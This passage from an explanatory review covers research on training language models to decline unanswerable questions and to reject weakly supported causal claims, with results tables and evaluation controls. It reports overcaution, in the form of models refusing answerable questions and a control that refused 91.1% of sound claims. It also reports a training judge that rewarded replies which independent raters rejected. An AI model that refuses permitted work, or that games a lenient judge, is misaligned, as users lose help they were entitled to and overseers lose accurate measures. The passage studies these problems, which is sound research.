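Some examples and models gave weaker results. Two training problems on which the model and its copy barely differed produced almost no gain. Two others made the model decline more than 6% of the answerable questions. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, ended at 73.1% overall, below the 75.5% it reached with the instruction.

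The trained behaviour also carried over to new subjects more than to new reasons for abstaining. The test questions that called for abstention lacked a necessary detail, as the training problem did. Li and Gu did not test obscure facts, and they acknowledge that the method won't help when neither the model nor its instructed copy detects any uncertainty. They also found that longer training made the model decline more of the hard science questions it should have attempted.

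The training did not seem to carry over to refusals on safety grounds. On 128 test requests, the 4-billion-parameter model refused 98.4% of the harmful ones, up from 93.8%, and still refused none of the harmless ones. Itai and colleagues found a link between the two kinds of refusal in the same model, but they did so by altering its internal activity directly. Such a link need not cause problems in every training run.

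### Claims that the evidence doesn't support

Many useful doubts concern judgements that can't be checked against an answer key. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (Yin, 2026) tested whether a model would notice that evidence was too weak for a causal claim, for example because a study had lost many of its participants or a third factor might explain the result. The model's instructions were to act on the analysis, with no invitation to evaluate the claim.

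Yin fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on examples and then used reinforcement learning with an AI judge. A control model went through the same training but with mismatched claims and answers. A third model had general reasoning training but none aimed at this task.

| Model | Correct refusals on 40 weak claims | False refusals on sound claims |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25% | 8.9% |
| General reasoning training | 10% | 28.5% |
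| Mismatched examples | 5% | 91.1% |
| Correctly matched examples | 100% | 1.1% |

The trained model also named the specific flaw in each weak claim. False refusals fell while correct refusals rose, which a general habit of refusing would not produce. The control did learn that habit from the mismatched examples. The fine-tuned model already scored 100% before reinforcement learning, so the test could not measure any gain from that second stage.

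The evidence for transfer is weaker than these figures suggest. All but five of the 281 sound claims resembled the training material. AI raters judged the weak claims, and Yin did not record which models they were. The choice of rater matters because the AI judge that supplied the training reward marked 56.2% of the control's replies as correct, while the separate raters accepted 5%. A developer should not use the judge from training as the only judge in the final test.

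Training also didn't make the model check calculations, which all four models almost never did. The training would probably help with claims whose flaw is visible in the description, but not with a sound-looking analysis that contains an arithmetic mistake.

### Learned doubt or a lower bar for declining

A rise in abstention could mean that a model has become better at detecting unanswerable questions, that it now acts on uncertainty it already had, or that it declines more of everything. Testers can easily detect the last by including answerable questions that closely resemble the unanswerable ones.

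The other two are harder to separate, because AUROC for abstention can improve in both cases. In the payphone experiment, Li and Gu used the original model's internal activity to train a probe to tell answerable from unanswerable questions. Its AUROC was 0.957 on the original model and 0.955 on the trained one, so the model had not become better at detecting missing information. It had become more likely to act on the gaps it detected. When the model noted a gap in its working, it still gave an unsupported answer 42.7% of the time before training and 4.5% of the time afterward.

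Yin's results look similar. When the prompt asked for an evaluation, the original model already rejected 75% to 85% of the weak claims. Much of the training's effect was therefore to make the model use an existing skill without being asked. This still helps users, but it suggests that the method will fail where the model lacks the skill.

The clearest evidence of better judgement comes from the selector, which is separate from the model that writes the answers. Its training raised AUROC from 0.78 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and from 0.65 to 0.79 on NQ-Open. Terven and colleagues also trained the simple filter on the same labels, but this could only rescale its existing score. The filter didn't improve, so the selector must have learned to recognise something new about right and wrong answers.

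A model that can tell the questions it can answer from those it can't may still lack self-knowledge, since it may have learned only which questions are hard for everyone. Moon tested this by training another copy of OLMo on labels that recorded what a different model knew. The copy trained on OLMo's own labels was no better than this one at choosing which questions to answer, so it had apparently learned general difficulty. Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better with its own labels. This control is worth including when a developer wants to claim that a model knows its own limits.

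Another useful control is an equal amount of extra training without the abstention examples. *Seeing the Options* (2026) used a similar control with a model that selects among candidates at each step on a website and can reject them all. The abstention stage improved accuracy on unfamiliar websites by 1.61 percentage points and the control stage improved it by 1.11, with wide variation between runs. Abstention rose by similar amounts after either stage, so the abstention examples may have contributed little.

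### Long answers, agents and the newest models

Most of these experiments used open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer and questions with short answers. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page covers current frontier models, but includes abstention tests only for factual recall. A high score on these tests doesn't show whether a model would notice a missing dose or reject a false premise. Outsiders also can't tell which public questions were in a frontier model's training data, so a developer should write some new questions.

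Long answers need a different kind of scoring. *AbstentionBench* counts a reply as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty or answers only part of the question, so a three-page report with one caveat might count. A better test would divide the report into factual statements, grade each one, and compare how often the model hedged the wrong statements with how often it hedged the right ones. The comparison should be within each report, because a reader needs to know which statements to check.

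The model that Arora and colleagues trained for caution in mathematics also did well on *AbstentionBench*, which is some evidence that the behaviour transfers between kinds of question. But that benchmark tests only single questions and replies. The website experiment comes closer to agent work, though choosing among candidates is much simpler than working alone for hours. The developer could extend the missing-file test to a longer task by removing the file halfway through, and also check whether the model invents a substitute or gives up on parts it could still finish.

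*TIAR* acknowledges that single questions don't capture exchanges in which a model asks for a detail and then continues. To test such an exchange, the developer should supply the missing payphone rate after the model asks for it. A model that has learned why it couldn't answer will then work out the cost, while one that has only learned to decline may decline again.
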